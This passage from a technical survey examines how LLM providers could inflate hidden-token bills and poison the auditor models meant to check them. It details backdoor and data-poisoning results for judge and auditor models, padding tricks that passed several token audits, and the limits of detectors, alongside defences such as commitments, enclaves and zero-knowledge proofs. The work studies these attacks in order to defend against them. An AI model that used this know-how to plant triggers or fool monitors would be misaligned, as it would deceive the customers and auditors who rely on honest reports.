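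Hoque and colleagues tested the backdoor on one auditor design with one public data set. They played the part of the provider and used no deployed service. The test is good evidence that an auditor model like PALACE can learn a hidden rule from supplied data. It does not show how strong the rule would be in other designs, and it gives no reason to think that any real provider has planted one.

### Backdoors in judge models

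Other auditor models might grade the quality or safety of a provider's answers instead of estimating a number. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in such judge models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls it the first formal study of the problem.

Tong and colleagues built a judge by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 100,000 records from Feedback-Collection, a public set of answers with scores from 1 to 5. They also trained the attacker's model, built on Llama 3 8B, to include the trigger in every answer. The judge then scored that model's answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, a standard test of chat models. The attack counted as a success when the judge gave an answer the top score.

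The experiments cover three levels of attacker access to the judge's training data. With minimal access, the attacker can write text that might end up in the data, for instance by posting it on the web, but cannot choose its score or whether anyone collects it. With partial access, the attacker also sets the scores, as a malicious annotator could. With full access, the attacker also chooses which records to alter. The table shows the results for one kind of trigger, with 10 percent of the training records poisoned.

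| Access | What the attacker controls | Average score before | Average score after | Answers with the top score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25 percent |
| Partial | Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0 percent |
| Full | Text, scores and choice of records | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8 percent |

None of the answers received the top score before the poisoning. GPT-4o-mini, the researchers' reference judge, gave the contestant's answers about 1.6 on average, near the bottom of the scale. Under full access, the poisoned judge gave these answers nearly perfect scores.

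Minimal access was much less reliable than it appears from the table. When Tong and colleagues tried two other kinds of trigger under minimal access, the average score fell slightly and no answer received the top score. Under full access, all three kinds worked, and between 62.5 and 93.8 percent of answers received the top score.

The difference arises partly from which records carried the trigger. Under minimal access, the attacker's text could carry the trigger only where the answer already deserved a high score, so the judge could learn to predict the score from the answer's quality without using the trigger. Under full access, the researchers altered only records whose original score was below the maximum, so the trigger was the only new feature that could account for the higher score.

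An attacker with full access also succeeded with far fewer altered records. With 1 percent of the records poisoned, the average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2 percent of answers received the top score. The attack also worked on judges built on two other open models. With 10 percent of the records poisoned, the judge based on Qwen1.5 gave the top score to 90 percent of the answers, and the one based on Llama 3 gave it to 78.75 percent.

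A provider that supplies an auditor's whole data set has full access by arrangement, so the full-access results most closely match its position. Tong and colleagues call full-access settings impractical, but they associate them with cases such as a downloaded poisoned model, sabotage inside an organisation or a hacked training system. The provider can also shape the clean records around the poisoned ones. But it does not choose the base model or the training method, so it would have to plan for those or experiment on its own copy.

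A provider that runs the service can also activate the backdoor more easily, by adding the trigger phrase to selected answers after the model has written them. Tong and colleagues instead had to train the contestant to produce the trigger, which then appeared in every answer.

The poisoned judges did not always behave normally without the trigger. Before the poisoning, the main judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 42.5 percent of the contestant's clean answers. After it, agreement ranged from 23.8 to 55.0 percent in the nine tests where the attacker raised its own score. Some of the variation is noise, since each of the 80 answers accounts for 1.25 percentage points, but a fall of almost 19 points suggests that the poisoning damaged the judge. An auditor with trusted scores to compare against might have noticed the fall.

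Two further tests used more specialised judges. One was a small safety model that labels users' prompts as safe or unsafe. According to the abstract of *BadJudge*, it passed toxic prompts as non-toxic 89 percent of the time after the researchers poisoned 10 percent of its training data. The detailed results give a figure of 82.87 percent. The judge already passed 45.03 percent of these prompts before the poisoning, so the backdoor accounts for a rise of about 38 points. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 92.7 percent.

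The other specialised judge ranked documents for a search system. After the researchers poisoned 20,000 of 200,000 training passages, the judge put the document with the trigger first for 96.9 percent of queries, compared with under 1 percent without the poisoning. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) also poisoned safety classifiers that developers retrain on collected attack samples.

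### Shares and absolute numbers

These tests measure poison as a share of the training records. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned documents can matter more. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

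The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

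Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how an auditor model learns. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned records, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records had little effect on the attack's success. The models' behaviour without the trigger and their general abilities also changed little.

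Whether the model sees enough examples to learn the trigger depends on the number of altered records, not their share of the data. The same 250 records make up 25 percent of a set of 1,000 but only 0.25 percent of a set of 100,000. A limit of 1 percent would allow 10 altered records in the smaller set and 1,000 in the larger one, and 1,000 could be enough for a backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula that shows how both quantities could matter:

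L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q · h))

L is the strength of the learned behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. There are p poisoned records and h honest ones. The value q measures how closely the honest records resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same kind of task). The constants c and a describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the trigger and to the task, respectively. The next table applies the formula to data sets with 5 percent poisoned records, using q = 1 and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, c = 1,500 and a = 50.

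| Total records | Poisoned records | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.76 |

The same share of poisoned examples can produce almost no backdoor in a small training set and a strong one in a large set. Clarke and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained language models on lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer in German generated the poisoned lists, which contained no German. The prompts paired with these lists contained a particular name. With 100,000 ordinary lists in the data, an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to answer in German whenever somebody used the name.

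Honest records strengthened the effect here too. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, 72 percent of its answers to prompts with the name were in German. Adding honest data is therefore not a dependable way to weaken a backdoor. But the formula is only a rough guide. It describes behaviour on prompts unlike the training task, and it does not explain why one model learned the German rule from a very large number of poisoned lists alone.

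The figure of 250 documents does not apply directly to token auditors. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the result concerns simple, low-stakes behaviours and may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The most effective backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used about 100 million poisoned tokens and had to survive further training on clean data. None of these studies measured how many poisoned records it takes to teach an auditor model to inflate a numerical estimate after a trigger.

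The number of altered records could matter for PALACE because Wang and colleagues intend the supplied data set to be small. Altering 5.2 percent of the records means 780 in a set of 15,000 but only 52 in a set of 1,000, which may be too few to implant a trigger. The provider writes every record, so it could alter a larger share, but a spot check would then be more likely to include an altered record.

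## Why can the auditor not detect the manipulation from the supplied data?

A spot check exposes an altered record only if the auditor can recognise one. Recognising one is difficult with hidden token counts, because an honest provider with a different model could have supplied the same record.

### Two providers, one data set

Suppose one provider's model uses about 1,500 hidden tokens on a typical question, and the provider supplies records showing this. A second provider's model normally uses about 500, but the provider generates the auditor's training data at a higher effort setting, which lengthens the traces to about 1,500 tokens, and presents the records as ordinary ones. Every label matches the length of its trace, so recounting the tokens would not reveal the manipulation. In principle, the two providers could supply identical files.

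If an honest provider and a dishonest one supply identical files, any test the auditor applies will flag both with the same probability, p. The test therefore wrongly flags the honest provider with probability p (the false-alarm rate) and fails to flag the dishonest one with probability 1 − p (the miss rate).

false-alarm rate + miss rate = p + (1 − p) = 1

If dishonest providers imitate honest ones so well that their data follows the same distribution, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest providers will miss 95 percent of dishonest ones. Flagging 5 percent of providers at random would do just as well. A cleverer test or more computing power would not help, because the data would still contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

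Most real forgeries differ at least slightly from honest data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, calculated how much a detector can gain from such differences. They measure the distance d between honest and altered records on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If the provider alters a share γ of N records, then for any detector

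false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − γ · N · d

With 1,000 records, a tenth of them altered, and a distance of 0.002, the two rates add up to at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.02, the formula gives the forger no guarantee. A provider that alters more records has to imitate honest ones more closely to keep the same guarantee.

This limit holds even for a detector that knows exactly how honest and altered records are distributed. An auditor of hidden tokens knows neither distribution. The provider therefore only has to imitate the records of some honest provider that the auditor would find believable, rather than its own honest records.

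Pichler and colleagues also proved that a detector that knows the honest distribution but not the attack cannot work against every possible attack unless the number of possible records is very small. For texts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires at least 5 × 10^49 training records to guarantee an average error of 5 percent, even when the distance is at least 0.9. With so many possible texts, hardly any appears twice, so counting repeats does not reveal which ones are too common. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations.

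### Validating on held-out records

Developers usually test a model on records that they kept out of its training. If these records come from the same provider, the model scores better when it repeats the provider's false labels. Suppose the provider relabels a whole group of requests from 500 tokens to 1,500. On the held-out records from that group, an auditor model that predicts 1,500 gets a perfect score, while one that predicts the true 500 is scored as 67 percent too low.

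Testing the model on held-out data also fails to reveal backdoors. A random split puts records with the trigger in both parts, so the model's inflated estimates match the false labels in the held-out part. If the provider instead supplies a separate validation file without the trigger, the model's ordinary estimates match the honest labels. Liu and Zou (2026) likewise note in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* that a compromised text classifier can appear fully functional if the unknown trigger never appears in the validation set.

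If a provider relabels only some of a group of similar records, the model cannot match both the honest and the false labels, so its error on held-out records rises. But the auditor doesn't know how large the error would have been without the false labels, and PALACE's average error on mathematics was already 36 percent with honest data.

### The trust paradox and the proxy gap

These failures explain the trust paradox that Hoque and colleagues describe, because a cheating provider can produce the supplied evidence as well as an honest one can. The proxy gap, the difference between what an audit checks and what it is meant to establish, is a separate weakness.

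Hoque and colleagues found both weaknesses in two other token audits. *CoIn* requires the provider to submit its reasoning trace in blocks and checks whether the meaning of the blocks fits the answer. The other audit, for services that show their reasoning, estimates how many tokens the visible text should contain and adds up the evidence of over-reporting across many requests. However, a tokenizer can split the same text into tokens in several ways, so the text alone does not determine the count.

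| Audit | What it checks | What the provider controls | Average or total inflation that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoIn* | Whether the reasoning blocks fit the answer | The submitted trace | 1,469 percent |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to an estimate | The answer and the training data | 247 percent |
| Statistical audit | Whether counts are consistent over many requests | The reported counts | 50.85 percent |

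The *CoIn* figure comes from appending copies of the whole trace, which fit the answer as well as the original does. An auditor can reject exact copies, but when the researchers added a few tokens to each copy, the auditor still accepted an average inflation of 687 percent. In the statistical audit, the researchers over-reported every tenth request by 10,000 tokens and under-reported the rest by 41 tokens each. The under-reports offset the over-reports in the audit's formula, but the total bill still rose.

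Training PALACE on data from another source would remove the provider's influence over the training but would not close the proxy gap, since the provider could still reword its answers to raise the estimates. Hoque and colleagues studied three designs and expect the same problem in any other that estimates a count from material the provider generates, but they don't claim that a sound token audit is impossible.

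### A proof from fairness audits

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved a similar result about online platforms in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. Regulators may require a platform to let an auditor query its decision model through an interface. The platform can connect this interface to a fair model while using an unfair one for its customers, which is called fairwashing.

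The proof assumes that the platform knows the auditor's queries and the fairness measure. If its real model would pass the audit, the platform answers honestly. Otherwise, it finds and returns a set of answers that would pass, so the auditor measures the fairness of the interface instead of the service. If no such set exists, no platform could pass an audit with those queries. The auditor cannot solve this by asking more questions, because the platform can answer those in the same way.

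A provider that supplies training data has even more freedom, because it writes both the questions and the answers. In both cases, the conclusion holds only if the auditor has no other source of data.

A second result in the paper is closer to the poisoning of an auditor model. Here the auditor has another data source but needs to calibrate the comparison. For example, it may have to guess people's gender from their names to match records from the two sources. If the guesses are right 94.2 percent of the time, an honest platform will produce about 58 mismatches in 1,000 comparisons, while one that changes 10 percent of the relevant answers will produce about 146. The auditor can recognize the excess only if it knows how accurate the guesses are. If the platform provides that figure and puts it at 85.4 percent, the auditor will expect 146 mismatches and find nothing wrong. Garcia Bourrée and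 colleagues conclude that platforms must never supply or influence the data used for this calibration.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary pattern

With a backdoor, an auditor may find the rule that the model has learned and still not know whether it is false. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data.

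They support this with two examples from image recognition. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels alone. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, but the trained model became more likely to label any picture with a hat "cat". In the other, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture still made an ordinary model more likely to label the whole picture "tennis ball", so the unaltered data had already produced something that works like a backdoor.

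Similar cases could easily arise in token audits. Answers that begin by promising a careful, step-by-step solution may follow longer reasoning. An auditor model trained on honest records would then learn to raise its estimate for such openings, as it would if a provider had attached false counts to them. To tell honest counts from false ones, the auditor needs to know how many tokens the service generated for those answers.

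Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors relies on some assumption, and that an attacker can try to violate it. The proof in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection* similarly implies that a detector has to assume something about the attack.

### Facts from outside the data

The argument for identical files fails if the auditor knows something about the true counts that the provider did not supply. For instance, if the service runs an openly released model, the auditor can run the same model and count the tokens. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that during the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one, which they could do only because they had access to both.

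Response times provide a rougher check. The customer in the chess case measured a range of speeds that includes 80 tokens a second. At that speed, 500 hidden tokens take 6.25 seconds and 1,736 take about 22. A provider that reported 1,736 tokens after 6.25 seconds would be claiming almost 280 tokens a second. But the provider can delay its answers, and an outsider rarely knows how fast the hardware is. The auditor also has to time live requests itself, because any times in the supplied records come from the provider. Timing can therefore expose large, careless inflation but cannot confirm a count.

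Figures from other providers are even weaker evidence, because reasoning lengths differ between models. They might justify questioning a provider whose model seems to need ten times as many tokens as competitors' models, but not one whose model seems to need 40 percent more.

The argument also assumes that the provider forges the labels carefully. In Hoque and colleagues' test without a trigger, the false labels were five times the true counts, so almost all of them should be multiples of five, compared with only about a fifth of honest counts. In a set of 15,000 records, altering a tenth would raise the number of multiples of five from about 3,000 to about 4,200. Chance alone would typically move it by about 50, so an auditor who checked the last digits would notice at once. The provider could prevent this by adding a small random amount to each label, and the researchers did vary the labels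 randomly in their backdoor test. If the auditor recounts the traces, the provider also has to lengthen them to match the false labels.

### Screening the supplied records

The simplest screen removes records with unusually high labels, on the assumption that false labels lie outside the normal range. Hoque and colleagues kept their false labels below 2,917 tokens, three standard deviations above the mean, so this filter would have removed none of them. The filter still limits how far a provider can inflate a single label, but the limit is calculated from the supplied data. A provider that presented all its traces as 50 percent longer would raise the limit to about 4,376 tokens. Token counts are also far from symmetrical (three standard deviations below the mean would be about −1,010 tokens), so the cut-off is likely to remove some honest long traces.

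Other methods train a model on the suspect data and look for records that affect it unusually. Khaddaj and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. After each method removed suspicious images, they trained a new model on the rest. The table shows how often that model correctly classified images with the trigger. The undefended models correctly classified about 87 percent of images without the trigger.

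| Method | Assumption about the altered images | 1.5 percent altered, false labels | 5 percent altered, true labels | 10 percent altered, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 20 | 42 | 52 |
| Activation clustering | They stand apart in the model's internal representation | 20 | 51 | 57 |
| SPECTRE | Same | 20 | 51 | 52 |
| Spectral signatures | Same | 31 | 86 | 72 |
| Inverse self-paced learning | They do not improve accuracy on clean images | 86 | 86 | 71 |
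| Khaddaj and colleagues' method | The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Khaddaj and colleagues define the strongest feature as the one for which an additional example changes the model's output most. They assume that this feature is the backdoor, which is reasonable because a backdoor has to be strong to work. However, they trained 100,000 small models for each experiment to measure feature strength, which would be very expensive with language models. In a token audit, a genuine sign of long reasoning could also be as strong as the trigger, and the method would then delete honest records.

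Some defences guarantee that a limited number of altered records cannot change the result, for example by training separate models on different parts of the data and combining their predictions. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, these guarantees cover only a few altered records if the model is to stay accurate. A provider that supplies the whole data set can alter more than that. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poison survives data filtering. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the data set and the trained model.

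### Searching the trained model for triggers

An auditor can also examine the model after training. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors and tested whether a defender could find the triggers. The defender had the model's weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

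One method tried each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, in about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, this shows only that a defender can often recognise it if it is already on the list. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the right one, though they found other strings that caused the same misbehaviour.

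False leads were common. In one safety classifier, the real trigger ranked first, but this was not enough to identify it because 97 percent of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could rule out many false leads by measuring how strongly each candidate changed the link between the model's weights and the behaviour, but no method found every backdoor.

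PALACE's auditor is better placed than the defender in these tests because it has the training data. It could list the phrases that occur in the supplied answers, insert each one into other answers, and see which raise the estimate. Such a search would probably have found the trigger in Hoque and colleagues' test, which more than tripled the average estimate, whereas the most effective single word they tried on the unpoisoned model added about 82 tokens. A trigger that depends on style or subject matter would be harder to list. *ToxScreen* includes a backdoor that is triggered whenever the conversation concerns a particular person, and Hughes and colleagues describe it as invisible to token searches.

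*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that many inputs can activate the same backdoor, and that some still work after current defences have neutralised the known trigger. An auditor who found one suspicious phrase would therefore do better to discard the affected records and retrain the model than to block the phrase.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the defender some theoretical support. It proves that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out, as with a secret key, if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. A defender who has the model and as many examples as it needed to learn the rule, each marked as containing the trigger or not, can learn the rule too by running the same training procedure.

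The proof assumes that the defender already has marked examples. PALACE's auditor holds the altered records but does not know which they are, and Kaneko says his result does not cover detecting whether a backdoor exists. The result would become useful once some of the false records were identified, for instance by a former employee. The auditor could then learn to recognise other answers that contain the trigger.

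An auditor that trains its own model also avoids a more serious threat. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an attacker who creates the model can hide a backdoor that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it uses. An auditor should therefore not accept a finished model from the provider, which does not have that control when it supplies only data.

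### Checking explanations and internal changes

Liu and Zou tested whether a classifier's explanations reveal a backdoor. They prompt the model for a label and a short reason, then measure how much of the reason's wording comes from the input. They assume that a trigger changes the label without producing a reason that fits the text. The defender first runs the model on 256 clean examples to learn what normal explanations look like.

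The check was tested on two language models, five classification tasks and four kinds of trigger. In most of the 40 combinations, almost no attack got past it, and it rejected at most 3.7 percent of clean inputs. In the worst case, about half the attacks got through. The check did much worse when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing explanations. Even with additional checks and 10 percent false alarms allowed, between 46 and 63 percent of those attacks succeeded. PALACE writes out some reasoning before its estimate, so an auditor could try a similar check, but it was designed for labels and would need changes to work with numbers.

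Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, looked for backdoors in image classifiers by training a small add-on module for each class that adjusts the model's weights to push it toward that class. If a backdoor already leads to the class, a smaller adjustment should be enough. They ran the test once with clean images and once with images generated from the model. The two versions agreed for about 70 percent of 89 backdoored models, and when they agreed, they identified the right class 98.4 percent of the time. If the evidence is unclear, the method can leave the model unchanged, which protects models without backdoors from unnecessary repairs. Like the check on explanations, the method needs a fixed set of classes.

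The risk of accusing an honest provider deserves more attention. Pichler and colleagues observed that almost all the defences they reviewed had been tested only on models with backdoors, so those tests could not measure how often the defences raised false alarms on clean models.

### Merging and other repairs

An auditor might also try to repair the model without first establishing that it has a backdoor. Tong and colleagues tested three repairs on their poisoned judge model. They rejected methods that edit the input, because a judge has to assess style as well as content, and rewriting an answer may change its score unfairly. Methods that reconstruct the trigger from the model's output are also hard to apply, because a judge writes comments and so has too many possible outputs to search.

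The most effective repair was merging, which averages the weights of two models trained from the same base. One model scored single answers and the other chose between pairs. The table gives the results for a rare-word trigger, with the provider's level of access to the training data. Before the poisoning, the judge gave these answers an average score of 1.51 out of 5.

| Repair | What it requires | Average score | Answers with the top score | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini |
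|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.90 | 93.8 percent | 45.0 percent |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Five trusted examples | 4.65 | 75.0 percent | 25.0 percent |
| Further training | Clean records | 2.79 | 6.25 percent | 35.0 percent |
| Merging | A second model from the same base | 1.62 | 0 percent | 53.8 percent |

Merging the two models worked with almost no downside, even though both were poisoned. Tong and colleagues attribute its success to dilution. Each model contributes only half of the merged weights, so neither backdoor remains strong enough to control the score. They base this explanation on earlier research in which only one of the models had a backdoor.

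The result is encouraging, but merging would not solve the problem for PALACE. It weakens a hidden trigger, with no obvious effect on false labels that have shifted the model's ordinary estimates. If two models have both learned to predict 1,500 tokens where the true count is 500, the merged model would probably still predict about 1,500. The auditor would also struggle to tell whether merging had worked, because Tong and colleagues measured its success with a trigger they already knew, and the auditor would not know the trigger.

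Several of these methods depend on a small set of clean data. Liu and Zou need it to set their threshold, Arazzi and Nocera use it to find and repair the backdoor, and Tong and colleagues do their further training almost entirely on it. The set has to come from a source independent of the provider, which could otherwise poison it too. Some audits can meet this requirement easily, because people can read a few hundred prompts and judge which are toxic, or score a few hundred answers. But nobody can tell from a prompt and an answer how many hidden tokens came between them, so an auditor of token counts has to get its clean records from someone who could observe the service at work.

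## What can data provenance prove about the supplied records?

If nobody outside the provider can observe the service, the auditor might ask the provider to prove that its records are sound. Data provenance is a verifiable account of where data came from, who produced it and whether anyone changed it. Wang and colleagues rely on something like provenance when they call the supplied data "verifiable", but records can be verifiable in different respects, and four claims matter for an auditor model.

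| Claim | Meaning for records of hidden tokens |
|---|---|
| Origin | The provider's own model produced the trace and the answer |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since the provider fixed it |
| Accuracy | The label equals the number of tokens the service generated |
| Representativeness | The records as a group show how many tokens the service normally uses |

Some of these claims can be true of a record while others are false. Suppose the service generated 600 tokens but the provider recorded 1,800. If the provider signs the record and doesn't change it afterwards, the record has integrity but its label is false. Suppose instead that the provider runs a prompt ten times and supplies only the longest trace, correctly labeled. The record has a genuine origin and an accurate label, but the auditor model is trained on an unusual case.

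### Signatures and commitments

A digital signature links a file to a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of a label has changed. Signatures therefore support integrity, but they support origin only weakly, because a provider can sign text that its model never wrote. A signature may still deter lying, since the provider could not deny having supplied a false count if the true one later came out.

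A commitment fixes data without revealing it. The provider computes

c = hash(m, r)

where m is the data and r is a random value that prevents anyone from guessing m from c. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same value. The provider hands over c first and reveals m and r later, and the auditor checks that they still produce c. This helps when the auditor inspects only part of the data, because the provider has to fix all of it before learning which part.

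*CoIn* applies this idea to hidden reasoning. The provider splits the trace into blocks and converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It hashes the embeddings for each token, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. This value, the root of the hash tree, commits the provider to the whole trace. To check one token, the auditor needs the token's embeddings and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a trace of 2,000 tokens, padded to 2,048 entries, that means 11 hashes per token checked. By default, the auditor starts with 30 percent of the blocks and samples 10 percent of the tokens in each.

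This check can catch a provider that reports 3,000 tokens but commits to only 2,000, because the provider could not produce the missing entries. *CoIn* acknowledges that a provider could evade the check by filling those entries with junk, so the system adds two small neural networks that score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer. In the original tests, the system detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated traces.

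The padded traces that Hoque and colleagues submitted still passed, with an average inflation of up to 1,469 percent, enough to turn 1,000 generated tokens into a bill for 15,690. The commitment worked as designed, but the provider had committed to the padded trace from the start. The provider can also compute the scores in advance and commit only to a trace that will pass, unless the auditor picks the scoring model after the commitment. Hoque and colleagues also trained a small language model to write fake blocks, which passed with an average inflation of 770 percent, so the provider does not need to copy its own text.

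Stricter scoring helps detect crude copying. Hoque and colleagues devised a rule that flags blocks with suspiciously similar scores. They calculated that it would detect 95 percent of copies with one added token, while wrongly flagging 7.4 percent of honest traces. With ten added tokens, the calculated detection rate fell to 56 percent. The rule does not target newly written fake blocks.

A commitment fixes what the provider submitted, but it does not show that the model generated it. Likewise, if the provider put 15,000 training records for an auditor model into a hash tree, it could no longer change their labels, but any labels that were already false would remain false.

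### Counting tokens inside protected hardware

Evidence for accuracy has to come from the computation itself. It could come from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor that shields a program and its data even from the machine's owner. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that identifies the program it is running. An auditor can then verify that a known program produced a result on the provider's machine, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the enclave.

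The simplest use would be a token meter, which Hoque and colleagues propose as an enclave that counts the tokens it processes and signs a receipt linking the count to the request. This would stop a provider from claiming it split the same visible text into more tokens. But the provider could still feed a padded hidden reasoning trace into the meter and receive a valid receipt for tokens the model never generated. The receipt would prove the length of the text that entered the meter, much as *CoIn*'s root fixes the text that entered the tree.

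To close this gap, the enclave has to cover the model's execution as well as the count. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite an overhead of about 20 percent for running a model on protected Nvidia H100 processors. They consider this approach secure but hard to adopt, because only certain Nvidia chips support it and providers that use Google's or Amazon's chips would have to redesign their systems.

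*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs only a small part of the model's computation in an enclave. The provider runs or fine-tunes the model on ordinary hardware, saves intermediate values at regular points and gives the customer their hashes. The customer later selects a part of the computation, such as four layers over three training steps, and an enclave on the provider's side recomputes it.

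Jin and colleagues check the integrity of the stored data by matching hashes, and the correctness of the computation by comparing recomputed values with the saved ones, allowing for rounding. *CoIn* has an equivalent of the first check but not of the second. Jin and colleagues' method depends on a published hash of the original model, which the customer has to accept as the right starting point, and it does not protect against attacks on the enclave.

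### Proving that the model ran

A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without trusting the hardware or seeing private inputs such as the model's weights. The main obstacle is the extra computing time. Jin and colleagues cite a system that can add as much as 15 minutes to generating a single token with a 13-billion-parameter model. Graphics processors also round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so an exact proof requires integer arithmetic, which these processors run inefficiently.

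*IMMACULATE* reduces the overhead by proving only a few requests, and it tolerates rounding differences by measuring them. The provider first publishes a hash of its model at full numerical precision. While answering each request, it records the data behind every choice of token, about one kilobyte per token, and returns a hash of this log with the answer and the token count. The auditor sends requests that look like a normal customer's. After receiving an answer, it reveals itself and demands a proof.

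The provider then reruns the full-precision model on the same prompt and forces it to choose the tokens in the log. At each step, the model scores every possible next token. The proof gives the distance between the logged and recomputed scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and confirms that the answer and the token count follow from the logged choices. Scores from an honest run differ from the reference only by rounding, while scores from a cheaper model differ much more.

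In honest runs of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the difference exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of steps. That share rose to 1.7 percent when Guo and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute, and to 11 percent when they substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

Recording the logs reduced the service's throughput by 0.3 to 1 percent. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal because the prototype reruns the model in an enclave on an ordinary processor. The system therefore does not need protected graphics processors, but the tested version still relies on trusted hardware.

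The guarantee also depends on how the provider behaves. Guo and colleagues assume that it cheats to save or make money, does so on at least 10 percent of requests, and cannot recognise the auditor. An auditor that checks 3,000 requests a day and acts on four or more alarms would catch such a provider on about a third of days if each audited request had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it. The provider would have about a two in a million chance of evading detection for a month.

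These calculations concern cheaper models and arithmetic. Guo and colleagues did not test inflated token counts, but they argue that the same method covers them because a provider that adds fake tokens is in effect running a different model. The proof does prevent a provider from simply reporting a higher token count, since the count has to match the log.

Padding is harder to detect. Once a language model begins to repeat a passage, it often assigns high probability to the next repeated word, so a trace padded with copies might differ from the reference at only a few steps. Copied text also defeated *CoIn*, so it is an important attack to test.

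If *IMMACULATE* were applied to an auditor model's training data, the provider would know which records it was preparing for the audit. In the published protocol, the provider also draws the random seed that determines the sampled tokens. It could therefore run the same prompt several times, keep only the longest output, and produce a valid proof for it. Guo and colleagues exclude cheating that increases the provider's computing costs. That is reasonable for live traffic, but a few extra runs for a small training set would cost little and could increase the provider's revenue from every later bill.

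### Receipts for every call

Du and colleagues address omitted records more directly with TOKENPROV. They designed it for services in which a software agent makes many model calls on a user's behalf and a broker passes each call to a provider. The user first signs an authorization that limits the models, calls and spending. Whenever a call passes from the agent to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign a record and keep a copy. The provider then signs a receipt stating the token counts and the charge.

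The auditor matches every call a provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. If the broker bills one receipt twice and leaves out another, the match fails. The provider can also submit its own copy of a handover record to reveal a call the broker omitted.

Even with signed receipts, the provider still determines the token count. The full design therefore requires an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to show that the count came from running a registered model on the accepted input. To save time, the provider can commit to the necessary data when it answers the call and generate the proof only if someone audits the request.

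With signed receipts alone, the system reached between 94.4 and 107.4 percent of normal throughput across five models. Figures above 100 percent reflect variation on shared hardware. Each request involved eight model calls and needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of extra processing before the response. The stored evidence took up about 140 kilobytes.

In a separate test, postponing the proofs cut the protocol's processing time during a request from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The total work hardly changed (1.32 seconds with immediate proofs and 1.34 with postponed ones), so a provider saves computation only if the auditor leaves some requests unchecked.

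The proofs that Du and colleagues timed cover the calculation of charges and some links between records, but not whether the model ran. Their hardware test measured how long it takes to sign a receipt with a protected key, while the token accounting ran outside the protected area. Producing evidence of the full execution would add much more than these low overheads, as the audited requests in *IMMACULATE* suggest.

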